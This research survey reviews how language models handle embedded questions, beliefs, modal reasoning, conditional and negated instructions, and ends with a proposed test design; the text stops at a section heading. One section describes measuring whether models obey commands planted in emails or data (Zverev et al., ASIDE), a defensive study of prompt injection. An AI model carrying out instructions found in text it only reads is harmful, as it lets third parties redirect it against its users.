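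The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. The study is also weaker evidence about presupposition than its title suggests. In most of the Sphinx examples, the user states the false claim or asks for an article supporting it. A question such as "Why did the Egyptians build the Sphinx east of the Nile?" would presuppose the claim in the linguist's sense, and a model would have to work out from the question's meaning that the user takes the claim for granted.

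The last two kinds of query are also commands. A model that writes a one-sided report may be following the user's instructions without endorsing the claim. Accuracy falls by 8 to 15 points by the third column, before any request for an article, and by 16 to 49 points by the last column. Much of the effect may therefore come from how models respond to writing tasks rather than how they interpret questions.

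### What a user says they believe

The best evidence about embedded clauses comes from tests of "that" clauses. KaBLE, a benchmark by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, includes a task in which the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". X is a true claim in 500 cases and a false one in another 500. The correct choice is always "yes", because the user has just stated that belief. Even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

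In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with 18 expressions in place of "believe", including "think", "was told" and "seriously doubt". They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain", but with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

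The averages hide large differences between models. When the wording was "believe" and the claim was false, Gemma 3 27B was right 97% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 93%, and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. Changing a single phrase could also affect accuracy a lot. The five largest models were right at least 73% of the time when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be "100% confident".

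Nguyen and Salim argue that when asked whether the user believes X, the models instead answer whether X is true. In one item, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B replied that the pope was Urban II and the rule was Muslim, and chose "no". Another language model sorted a sample of 9,000 outputs by their main line of reasoning, and 43% checked the facts in this way. On false claims, those outputs were right 25% of the time, while the others were right 76% of the time. The reversed gap for "seriously doubt" fits the same explanation. The models seem to have been judging whether the user's attitude was correct, and a user who doubts a false claim is right to do so.

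To test whether checking facts causes the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt. The table shows the ten models' average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

| Expression | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told that the job is not fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
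| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models can evidently do much better on this task than their default replies suggest, but a model that always chose "yes" would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes". They acknowledge that nobody has tried the task with questions like "Do I not believe X?". The instruction may therefore have helped partly by making the models more agreeable.

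In a further experiment that partly addresses this concern, Nguyen and Salim reduced the weight that the models gave to the words of the claim while generating a reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When the same model was asked whether false claims were true, where the right answer is "no", its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "yes". The other nine models improved little or not at all.

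This error resembles the reply habit described earlier, in which a model reads "Ben wonders whether the door is closed" and replies about the door. In both cases, the model responds to the embedded clause and ignores the verb that embeds it, so similar errors seem likely with "wonder whether". They might even be worse, because the embedded clause is itself a question and chat models learn to answer questions. But all 18 expressions came with "that" clauses, so this prediction remains untested. KaBLE's "yes" items would also be a poor template for such a test, because a model can answer them correctly just by noticing that the question repeats the statement.

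Tests of "know" have to allow for uses that don't imply truth. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the preprint that introduced KaBLE, gives the example "I knew Hillary Clinton would win the election". This use usually needs the past tense or a suitable context. KaBLE uses the present tense without context, and a test of "knows whether" could do the same.

### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

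The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but sounds absurd when asserted. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The oddness should disappear if the speaker is not asserting anything. Moore's paradox can therefore test whether a model takes force into account, separately from truth conditions.

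Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They selected 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model. They completed each statement in three ways, to make a coherent sentence ("but that's okay"), Moore's sentence ("but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). The models had to say whether each sentence made sense when a person called Robin sincerely said it. Like people, nearly all the models accepted the coherent sentence most often and the contradiction least often. Paraphrasing Moore's sentence did not generally make it more acceptable to them.

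The researchers then changed the situation but kept the words. Robin now had to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment, "but I don't believe that". Acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points for models that wrote out their reasoning and by 40 for models that did not. For the coherent sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. When Robin had not read the first half from the worksheet, the changes were −4 and 10 points. So the models' judgements depend on whether Robin is asserting the sentence or reading it aloud.

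Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models work this out by thinking about Robin. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say Moore's sentence in 12 situations and then, in a separate prompt, how likely each situation was if she had said it. The two sets of ratings should agree about which situations are possible. But models that wrote out their reasoning accepted many situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, Robin would never have said the sentence. The share of such situations ranged from 27% to 58% across model families. The reasoning often named Moore (in over 89% of cases for Qwen and Haiku), which suggests that the models were recalling a famous example.

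The exact size of the mismatch depends on how one converts ratings from 0 to 10 into "possible" and "impossible", and a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Still, the result is a warning for tests of questions, because a model might recognise semanticists' famous examples, such as "believe whether", from a textbook. Zheng and colleagues suggest extending their method to promises and questions, which also depend on the speaker's state of mind.

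### Who knows the answer

The same study contains a small test of "know whether". Besides Moore's sentence, Zheng and colleagues gave the models "I don't know whether" followed by the statement, and asked if this sentence was true in each of the 12 situations. In one situation, the statement is true and Robin has good evidence for it, but she believes it is false. She does not know whether the statement is true, because her opinion about it is wrong. A model that treated "know whether" as "have an opinion about whether" would get this case wrong.

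However, these judgements were used only as part of the analysis of Moore's paradox. The main scores combine "I don't know whether" with three other sentences, so they do not show how well the models handled it on its own. Zheng and colleagues also had no reason to compare it with "know that" or "wonder whether".

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and know, also bear on whether models understand questions. *FANToM* (2023), by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, uses conversations in which people leave and come back, so they miss part of what is said. Suppose Cem steps out, Ann tells Ben that her dog is a spaniel, and Cem returns. The tester asks what breed Ann's dog is, and then which characters know the correct answer to that question. A model should list Ann and Ben. The models of 2023 did far worse than people on the benchmark as a whole.

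The task resembles judging whether "Cem knows what breed Ann's dog is" is true. But the question appears on its own, and the task refers to it with the phrase "know the correct answer to this question", so the model never has to combine "know" with an interrogative clause. The model could also succeed by tracking who was present when Ann mentioned the dog. Since the dog has only one breed, nobody can know just part of the answer, as Gus does when he knows only that Ann left, or combine the right answer with a wrong one, as Emil does.

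None of these studies compares "Dora knows whether Ann left", "Dora knows that Ann left" and "Dora wonders whether Ann left" in matched items. None describes what Dora and Emil believe and then asks a model whether they know who left, so the studies provide no evidence about which exhaustive reading current models apply.

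## Tests of commands in pretrained language models

Researchers can test commands by asking a model what a command requires or by checking whether the model does what it was told. The two methods can give different results, because a model might work out that a word limit applies to only one part of a report and then exceed it, or might stay within the limit because it usually writes briefly, without having worked out where the limit applies.

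### What follows from "must" and "may"

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models 640 short problems about obligation and permission, each with one premise and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The problems cover 11 patterns, including Ross's paradox, the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", and free choice, the step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan". The textbook logic of obligation and permission accepts the first step and rejects the second. Ordinary intuition does the opposite, and Ozeki and colleagues used intuition as the standard for these patterns.

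The table gives the percentage of expected answers when the prompt contained no solved examples and no request to reason step by step.

| Model | Must A, so must A or B (expected: no) | May A or B, so may A (expected: yes) | May A, so may A or B (expected: no) | Must A, so may A (expected: yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 91.7 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
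| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 100.0 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| Phi-4 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 68.3 |

(The paper's detailed results have the two middle columns the other way round. That must be a slip, because they would then give GPT-4o a perfect score on a group of items from which the paper prints one of its errors.)

The free-choice scores are misleading without those in the next column. Llama 3.3 70B always accepted the step from "You may sing or dance" to "You may sing", but it also always accepted the reverse. Together, the two steps imply that anyone who may sing may also dance, or do anything else. A model that understood "or" as offering a choice would have to reject one of them. Phi-4 comes closest to being consistent, though it missed free choice in 30% of cases.

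A model can also reject Ross's inference for the wrong reason. It might answer "no" because the second option is something bad, such as lying, burning a letter or evading taxes. Some items used made-up words, which don't describe anything bad. GPT-4o mini rejected the inference in 80% of the items with real content but in only 20% of those with made-up words. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, rejecting it in 25% of the items with real content and 55% of those with made-up words, so the badness of the second option cannot explain every model's answers. Each percentage is based on 20 items.

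When the prompt included a solved example of every pattern, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B rejected Ross's inference every time. But one of those examples was Ross's own letter example, so the models could have matched its form without working out what "or" contributes to the meaning.

There is a problem with the labels in the last column. GPT-4o accepted only 57% of the inferences from "must" to "may", yet it always accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency and trace much of it to wording. In one item, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o replied that a duty leaves no choice, which seems a fair reading of "can choose to".

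The same group's next study gives more reason to doubt the label. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) count inferring "You may also not take the train" from "You may take the train" as good everyday reasoning. If "may" conveys this, then "You may take the train" cannot follow from "You must take the train", because you would be free not to take a train you have to take. A model that reads "may" in the everyday way therefore loses marks in the first study and gains them in the second.

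The 2026 study compares four reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, with three models that are not. All seven have open weights. The study tests ten patterns with 20 problems each, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with everyday judgement.

| Inference | Everyday answer | Textbook answer | Reasoning models | Other models, told to reason step by step | Other models, answering directly |
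|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | yes | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Must A, so must A or B (Ross) | no | yes | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| May A or B, so may A (free choice) | yes | no | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| May A, so may also not A | yes | no | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and it is cold. | no | no | 100.0 | 88.3 | 56.7 |

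The reasoning models mostly gave the textbook answers, accepting Ross's inference and rejecting free choice. The models that answered directly almost never rejected Ross's inference and nearly always accepted free choice. They also failed to reject many plainly bad inferences, such as the one about rain and cold, so some of their success with free choice may come from a bias against answering "no". Only the middle group did reasonably well on both patterns, though half of its answers on Ross's inference were wrong.

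These scores depend on how the models interpreted "follows". Ozeki and colleagues repeated the test with an added instruction, either to use strict formal logic or to consider what people would naturally infer. For the problems on which logic and intuition disagree, they subtracted the share of intuitive answers from the share of formal answers, so that 1 means fully formal and −1 fully intuitive. Without an added instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 0.45. It scored 0.99 when told to use formal logic and −0.52 when told to use everyday intuition. Much of its original "error" therefore came from applying the everyday standard instead of the formal one. The larger gpt-oss model fell only from 0.75 to −0.01 under the everyday instruction, so it still gave the formal answer about half the time. The everyday labels come from the literature and from annotators trained in logic,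 and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked them against ordinary people's judgements at scale.

An older study, *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024), converted experiments on people into text for models. Three open boxes contain coloured balls, and a closed "mystery box" has the same contents as one of them. In the critical case, every open box holds a yellow ball and none holds a blue one. A child then says that it is possible that the mystery box contains either a yellow ball or a blue ball. This is literally true, but it is misleading if it conveys that blue is possible. The participant judges the child's sentence "good" or "bad", so the task doesn't use the word "follows".

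Models varied widely in how closely they matched people on free choice. On a scale where 1 means that a model's acceptance rates perfectly predict people's, Mixtral-Instruct reached 0.75, GPT-3.5 reached 0.53 and the largest Llama 2 model scored 0. These models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because a participant can answer well only by working out what "or" conveys in the situation.

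All these sentences are statements, so the results bear on commands only indirectly. If Kaufmann is right that a command has the same content as a "should" statement, a model that makes errors with "must" probably makes them with commands too. If a command adds to a to-do list or changes preferences, a model could handle "must" but not commands, or the reverse. A more direct test would use an imperative and ask whether the listener complied. For example, Ann says to Ben, "Post the letter or hand it in at reception. I don't care which," and Ben hands it in at reception. When asked whether Ben did as he was told, the model should answer "yes", but it should answer "no" if Ann said only "Post the letter".

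The 2025 study also tests inferences with "if", which are relevant to commands that are not in force. "If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" do not imply that Mia need not submit assignments, because another rule may require her to. GPT-4o applied such rules perfectly when the condition held but was much less reliable when it did not. In an item about driving licences, both Llama models accepted the same kind of invalid inference even after seeing solved examples. The mistake is natural because people often say "if" when they mean "only if".

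### Scoring instructions with several parts

Tests of execution give the model a real imperative, and a program or another model checks the reply. IFEval, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several benchmarks and classifies IFEval as joining its requirements only by "and". A model can satisfy such a list one item at a time, so a high score is weak evidence of composition.

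*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which adds two ways of joining requirements. A chain puts steps in order, and a selection uses a condition to determine which requirement applies. Its instructions therefore include "if", unlike the artificial commands of SCAN. They can also nest one structure inside another. The benchmark has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions for scoring the replies.

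The scoring rule has to say what happens to later steps when an earlier one fails. In ComplexBench, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Thinking Fails*, a reply that fails a requirement automatically fails everything that depends on it. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, use a gentler rule. They use the score as a reward for training models, by the following steps:

1. Each basic requirement gets 1 if the reply satisfies it and 0 if it does not.
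2. For requirements joined by "and", the score is the average.
3. In a sequence, each earlier failure halves the credit for every later step, and the score is the average of what remains.
4. For "if … else", only the branch whose condition holds counts.
5. For nested structures, the same rules apply from the inside out.

One of their examples has a three-step sequence, a conditional and a separate requirement about commas. The reply does not begin with the word "READY" as required, but it carries out the other two steps, so the sequence scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.33. The article in the prompt is about finance, so only the finance branch of the conditional counts, and the reply scores 1 for meeting both of its requirements. It scores 0 for breaking the requirement about commas. The average of the three scores is 0.44.

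A plain average over the six requirements in force would give the same reply a score of 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Under ComplexBench's rule, it would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 if the second and third steps depend on the first. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare even when the instructions look alike.

The scoring rule for "if … else" fits the idea that a conditional command is not in force when its condition fails. But because the rule doesn't score the inactive branch, a reply that carries out both branches gets full marks whenever the two are compatible. For example, given "If the article is about finance, end with a list of companies; otherwise, end with a list of places," a model that always gives both lists would pass without using the condition. To catch this, the scorer must also check that the reply leaves out what the inactive branch asks for.

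An instruction with "if" and no "else" is also hard to score when the condition is false, because it has no active branch. A tester can still check whether the model acts as though the command were in force.

Ren and colleagues report results for the ComplexBench instructions that combine chains and selections. They tested two versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, before and after training with the structured reward.

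| Model | All of ComplexBench | Chain and selection, depth 2 | Chain and selection, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 55.2 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| Distill-Qwen 7B after training | 61.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 |
| Distill-Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 64.1 | 54.7 |
| Distill-Qwen 14B after training | 75.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

Both models did worse on nested instructions than on the benchmark as a whole. Training helped most at depth 3 or more, where the larger model gained 14.4 points. However, according to the original paper, only 30 nested instructions are at depth 2 and 55 at depth 3 or more, so a few replies can noticeably change these averages.

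The other evidence that the training taught the models structure is weaker than it seems. When Ren and colleagues removed the rule that only the active branch counts, the smaller model's score on IFEval fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. But IFEval has no conditional instructions. The rule evidently improved the training signal in general, but we can't tell from this result whether it made the model better at "if".

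### Is the structure hard, or are there just too many demands?

In ComplexBench, instructions with more nesting also tend to ask for more things and come with more text to read. A low score on them could mean that a model does not combine the parts correctly, or it could result from the extra requests or the extra text.

| Structure | Depth | Instructions | Average number of requirements | Average length in characters |
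|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 475 | 4.1 | 279 |
| Chain | 1 | 70 | 4.9 | 352 |
| Chain | 2 | 170 | 6.3 | 487 |
| Selection | 1 | 80 | 2.1 | 753 |
| Selection | 2 | 224 | 3.1 | 664 |
| Selection | 3 or more | 46 | 3.8 | 1,410 |
| Chain and selection | 2 | 30 | 3.6 | 440 |
| Chain and selection | 3 or more | 55 | 5.3 | 399 |

Depth 3 instructions with both structures have 5.3 requirements on average, compared with 3.6 at depth 2. When later steps depend on earlier ones, the extra requirements alone lower the score. Suppose a model carries out any step correctly 90% of the time, whatever steps surround it, and each step depends on all those before it. With two steps, the expected score is (0.9 + 0.81) ÷ 2, or about 86%. With five steps, it is about 74%. The score is lower because an early failure cancels more later steps, not because the model is worse at combining them.

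All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this effect. *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 tasks in which a model must follow a workflow, such as booking a flight, with conditions that determine which steps to take. Some workflows call on others without announcing it, so the model has to infer when to start a sub-task and where to return afterwards. Of the eight models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the researchers' threshold for these tasks. But some tasks need very long sequences of actions, and a single wrong step means failure. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. The tasks also require planning, memory and the use of software tools, so a model could fail them even if it understood every condition.

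The best evidence that models break requirements they have understood comes from Li and colleagues, who tested models on IFEval and ComplexBench with and without an instruction to think step by step. Scores on ComplexBench fell for every model they tested when the instruction was added, even though thinking should help a model work out what a complicated instruction means. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 66.8% to 60.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69.8% to 67.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.1 points. On IFEval, whose requirements need almost no composition, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

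When Li and colleagues read the replies, they found that reasoning helped with fixed formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual demands about words, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model concentrated on content and lost track of simple limits, or when it added a helpful explanation that the user had ruled out. Models exceeded word limits, used commas when told not to, and added English comments to replies that were supposed to be entirely in another language. In these cases the models failed to keep to a requirement while doing something else, which is different from misunderstanding a phrase such as "only in French". The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but tests would still need to separate the two kinds of failure.

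A tester can separate them by first measuring each requirement on its own. Suppose a model writes a numbered list in 95% of cases when asked, keeps a reply under 50 words in 90%, and correctly judges whether an article is about finance in 98%. It is then told, "If the article is about finance, write a numbered list; otherwise, keep your reply under 50 words." For finance articles, the model should succeed about 0.98 × 0.95 = 93% of the time if the conditional adds no difficulty. A success rate of 60%, unlike one of 90%, would suggest that the model has trouble with the conditional, especially if it did well on the same two requirements joined by "and". The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the comparison with "and" is safer.

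The tester can also ask the model, after it replies, which requirement applied to the article. If the model answers "the numbered list" but did not write one, it probably composed the instruction's meaning correctly and then failed to carry it out. If it names the word limit and kept to it, it misinterpreted the condition or the article.

### Negation

Tests of negative instructions are simple to score, but the results are easy to misinterpret. If a model is told not to use commas and its reply has none, it may have followed the instruction, or it may have written a short reply that would have had no commas anyway. The reply is evidence of following the instruction only if the model normally uses commas when given the same request without it.

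A matched pair deals with this by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the negation. The advantage is clearest with robots, because the scene limits what they can do. Suppose a robot faces a tray with a red cup and a blue cup beside it, both equally easy to reach. The table compares three instructions in this scene.

| What the robot does | Put the red cup on the tray. | Don't put the red cup on the tray. | Put a cup on the tray, but not the red one. |
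|---|---|---|---|
| Moves whichever cup the instruction mentions | obeyed | disobeyed | disobeyed |
| Stays still | disobeyed | obeyed | disobeyed |
| Always moves the blue cup | disobeyed | obeyed | obeyed |
| Takes account of "not" | obeyed | obeyed | obeyed |

A robot that cannot move always obeys the plain prohibition, so scores on negated instructions mean little on their own. An average over affirmative and negated instructions hides the problem, because a robot that ignores "not" and one that never moves both score 50% on the first two instructions. The tester should count a pair as correct only if the robot gets both instructions right. The third instruction adds a positive task, so a robot cannot comply by doing nothing.

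Keeping the scene fixed also distinguishes failures of language understanding from failures of motor skill. A robot that drops cups will drop them under both the first and third instructions, and a separate request for the blue cup shows whether it can pick that one up. If it can, and it reliably moves the red cup on request but also moves the red cup when told to choose another, it is failing to take account of "not".

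A text-based test can pair the same product description with "Mention the price" and with "Don't mention the price". A third prompt with no instruction about the price shows what the model does by default. If the model mentions the price in 95% of default replies and 5% of replies under the prohibition, the word "don't" has clearly had an effect. This doesn't show that the model composes negation correctly in longer instructions. "Don't mention the price and the delivery date" has the two readings set out earlier, and the tester would have to specify which one is meant.

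The scope of "not" matters for obligations too. "You are not required to use the internet" removes an obligation, while "You are required not to use the internet" imposes one. In the 2025 study of obligation and permission, Ozeki and colleagues found that GPT-4o never wrongly inferred "not allowed" from "not required", while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 45% of cases. GPT-4o had more difficulty with the valid inference from "not permitted to" to "mandatory not to". It accepted this inference in every item that agreed with common sense, such as one about littering, but in only 45% of the items that contradicted common sense. Composition should give the same result whatever the action is, so this difference suggests that the model was partly judging the content.

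### Commands in other people's text

So far, the user has wanted the model to act. Models also read emails, web pages and documents that contain commands for somebody else. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the model has to treat any imperative in the email as part of the text to summarise.

Egor Zverev, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure of how well models keep the two apart. A prompt has an instruction part, such as a request for a summary, and a data part, such as the text to be summarised. The tester adds a small harmless command whose execution leaves a recognisable word in the reply. It might ask for the name of a particular capital city. Each item runs twice, once with the extra command in the instruction part and once with it in the data part. The separation score is

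number of items in which the model carries out the command as an instruction but not as data ÷ number of items in which it carries out the command as an instruction.

Suppose there are 100 items, and the model carries out the extra command in 80 of them when it is in the instruction part. In 50 of those 80, it also does so when the command is in the data, so the score is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The score is calculated from only those 80 items because a model that ignores most extra commands wherever they appear has not separated instructions from data. For the same reason, the score should be read alongside the 80%, which is how often the model follows the command when it should.

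Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, and none achieved high separation between instructions and data. Rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models either brought little improvement or made the models less useful. In a later paper, *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev and other colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their method rotates the lists of numbers that represent text in the data part, so the same word enters the network in a different form depending on whether it is in the instructions or the data. Models trained this way separated the two much better, with no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

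This measure concerns the position of a command in the prompt rather than the grammar around it. In both positions, the extra command is usually a main clause, without quotation marks or an introduction such as "Ann told Ben to". A model can interpret every sentence correctly and still fail by treating a command in an email as an instruction from the user.

To test how a model interprets a command, researchers have to present the command in different linguistic settings. They can give the command, quote it, report it or ask the model to classify it.

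| Use of the command | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Name a primary colour. | Name one |
| Quoted | The card reads, "Name a primary colour." What is written on the card? | Repeat the words on the card |
| Reported | Ann told Ben to name a primary colour. Who has to answer? | Ben |
| Classified | Is "Name a primary colour" a question or a command? | A command |

All four contain the words "name a primary colour", but only the first is a request for a colour. A model that replies "red" to the others is responding only to the inner clause, as models did with "I believe that".

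Each example specifies a task because a reported command, like an embedded question, can be an indirect request. A user who writes "My manager told me to write an apology to the customer" probably wants help with the apology.

### Misreading the sentence or misjudging who is in charge

A model that obeys a command it should only have described may have made either of two errors. It may have composed the sentence's meaning incorrectly, treating "Ann told Ben to name a colour" as if it were "Name a colour". Or it may have correctly interpreted the sentence as Ann addressing Ben, but wrongly treated her command as one it should follow. Interpreting sentences better would not correct the second error.

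Crossing the form of the command with its source gives the two explanations different predictions.

| Where the command appears | "Name a primary colour." | "Ann told Ben to name a primary colour." |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's own request | Carry it out | Do not carry it out |
| In an email that the user wants summarised | Do not carry it out | Do not carry it out |

A model that misreads reports should make errors in the top right cell, where the user has full authority but has not given the order. A model that reads sentences correctly but gives emails too much authority should make errors only in the bottom left. If a model obeys in all four cells, it may have one problem or both, and the tester has to ask further questions to find out.

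The obvious question to ask the model is who told whom to do what. If the model has just named a colour and then answers that Ann told Ben to name one, it can extract the right relation from the sentence. This makes a simple misreading unlikely but still possible, since the question may prompt the model to analyse the sentence more carefully than it did the first time. Asking the question before the model replies in half the trials, and afterwards in the other half, would show whether the extra attention changes its reply.

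The tester can also change who has authority while keeping the sentence the same. The user might add "Do whatever Ann tells Ben to do" or "You are Ben, and Ann is your manager", which makes naming a colour the right response to the same report. A model that distinguishes the report from a direct command should name a colour only when the extra sentence is present, whereas one that obeys every clause after "told" will name a colour either way. To check that the model has kept track of who told whom, the tester can swap the names in the report, so that Ben tells Ann, and see whether the model stops naming a colour.

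The results on separation concern the bottom left cell. *ASIDE* marks text by its source, so it should help a model ignore a direct command in an email. It doesn't help with a reported command in the user's own request, because all the text there has the same mark. If a model with this architecture still obeyed "Ann told Ben to name a primary colour" when the user wrote it, the reason could not be that the model misjudged an email's authority.

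There is some evidence that models can distinguish using a sentence from repeating it. In the experiment on Moore's paradox described earlier, they judged Robin's words differently when she was reading them from a worksheet. But the models were judging someone else's speech. A chat model that receives a command has also been trained to respond to it, and this training could lead it to respond even when it would describe the sentence correctly if asked.

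## How to build a behavioural test that separates composition from shortcuts

The design below compares "knows that", "knows whether" and "wonders whether" in matched items, and adds a matching set of commands. It is a proposal, so its numbers are calculations, not results. Each item gives the model a short story that establishes the facts, then a sentence to judge or a command to act on. The tester chooses the stories so that each shortcut the test is meant to detect leads to a wrong response on at least one item.

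### Six shortcuts

- *Reading "whether" as "that".* The model treats "Dora knows whether Ann left" as "Dora knows that Ann left".
- *Answering the embedded question.* When someone asks if that sentence is true, the model replies about Ann, saying "yes" if she left and "no" if she stayed.
- *Judging by the verb alone.* The model checks that Dora is well informed, as "knows" requires, and ignores what the clause says.
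- *Matching words.* The model says "yes" because the story contains the words "Ann left".
- *Obeying a reported command.* The model reads "Ann told Ben to write a word" and writes the word.
- *Dropping the condition.* The model carries out "If it is raining, write a word" on a dry day.

Older models made mistakes of this general kind. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked models whether "Someone has given birth" follows from a sentence about a particular princess giving birth. It does, and it still does if the sentence begins with "We are happy that", but not if it begins with "I hope". The June 2023 version of GPT-4 said that such conclusions followed in 97% of cases with "hope" and similar verbs, whereas people never said so. Word matching cannot fully explain these mistakes, because GPT-3.5 accepted the conclusion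 more often when "I hope" or a similar phrase was added, even though this made a smaller proportion of the sentence's words match the conclusion.

### Stories for "knows" and "wonders"

Ann was at a party. The rest of the story has two parts, each with two versions:

- Cem texted his brother that Ann left, and he was right. / Cem texted his brother that Ann left, but he was wrong, because she stayed.
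- Dora has guarded the only door all evening and missed nothing. / Dora is at home, has heard nothing, and keeps asking, "Is Ann still at the party?"

This makes four stories, all containing the words "Ann left". The model reads one story and answers whether a sentence about Dora is true. The table gives the correct answer and the answer each shortcut would produce, with wrong answers in italics. "Informed" means Dora is guarding the door, and "curious" means she is at home asking.

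| Dora … Ann left | Ann | Dora | Correct | "Whether" as "that" | Answers about Ann | Verb alone | Matches words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows that | left | informed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| knows that | stayed | informed | no | no | no | *yes* | *yes* |
| knows that | left | curious | no | no | *yes* | no | *yes* |
| knows that | stayed | curious | no | no | no | no | *yes* |
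| knows whether | left | informed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| knows whether | stayed | informed | yes | *no* | *no* | yes | yes |
| knows whether | left | curious | no | no | *yes* | no | *yes* |
| knows whether | stayed | curious | no | no | no | no | *yes* |
| wonders whether | left | informed | no | – | *yes* | no | *yes* |
| wonders whether | stayed | informed | no | – | no | no | *yes* |
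| wonders whether | left | curious | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| wonders whether | stayed | curious | yes | – | *no* | yes | yes |

(The dashes are there because "wonders that Ann left" is ungrammatical, so the first shortcut makes no clear prediction.)

Three of the twelve items are useless for this purpose, because every shortcut gives the right answer. They include the most natural item to write first, in which Ann left, Dora saw her go, and the sentence is "Dora knows whether Ann left". Four of the other nine are enough to catch every shortcut in the table:

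1. Ann stayed and Dora is informed. "Dora knows that Ann left." (no)
2. Ann stayed and Dora is informed. "Dora knows whether Ann left." (yes)
3. Ann left and Dora is curious. "Dora knows whether Ann left." (no)
4. Ann stayed and Dora is curious. "Dora wonders whether Ann left." (yes)

The first two items have the same story and differ in one word. Without the "knows that" item, a model that judges by the verb alone would get everything right. Each shortcut produces its own pattern of answers, so the wrong answers help identify which shortcut a model is using. A model that answers about Ann replies "no, no, yes, no", and one that matches words replies "yes" four times. In half of the sets, the tester should swap "left" and "stayed" throughout, so that a preference for one of these words cannot help.

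A model might also fail because it misunderstood the story. The tester should therefore ask separately whether Ann left and whether Dora has made up her mind about it. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) uses this kind of check in a benchmark of robot instructions. It fixes the objects and possible actions, varies the instruction, and separately scores combined instructions whose parts the model has already handled correctly one at a time.

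Their results also show why it helps to work out what answers the shortcuts would give before running a model. One of their combined instructions is "Inspect exactly the following 2 objects: object_3 and object_4, excluding object_2." A model can get this right by copying the first two names after the colon. Copying does not work for "Inspect all listed objects excluding object_2; do not inspect object_3." Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on the first type of instruction and 5% on the second. If these examples are typical of their types, the perfect score is weak evidence of composition.

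### Commands with something else to do

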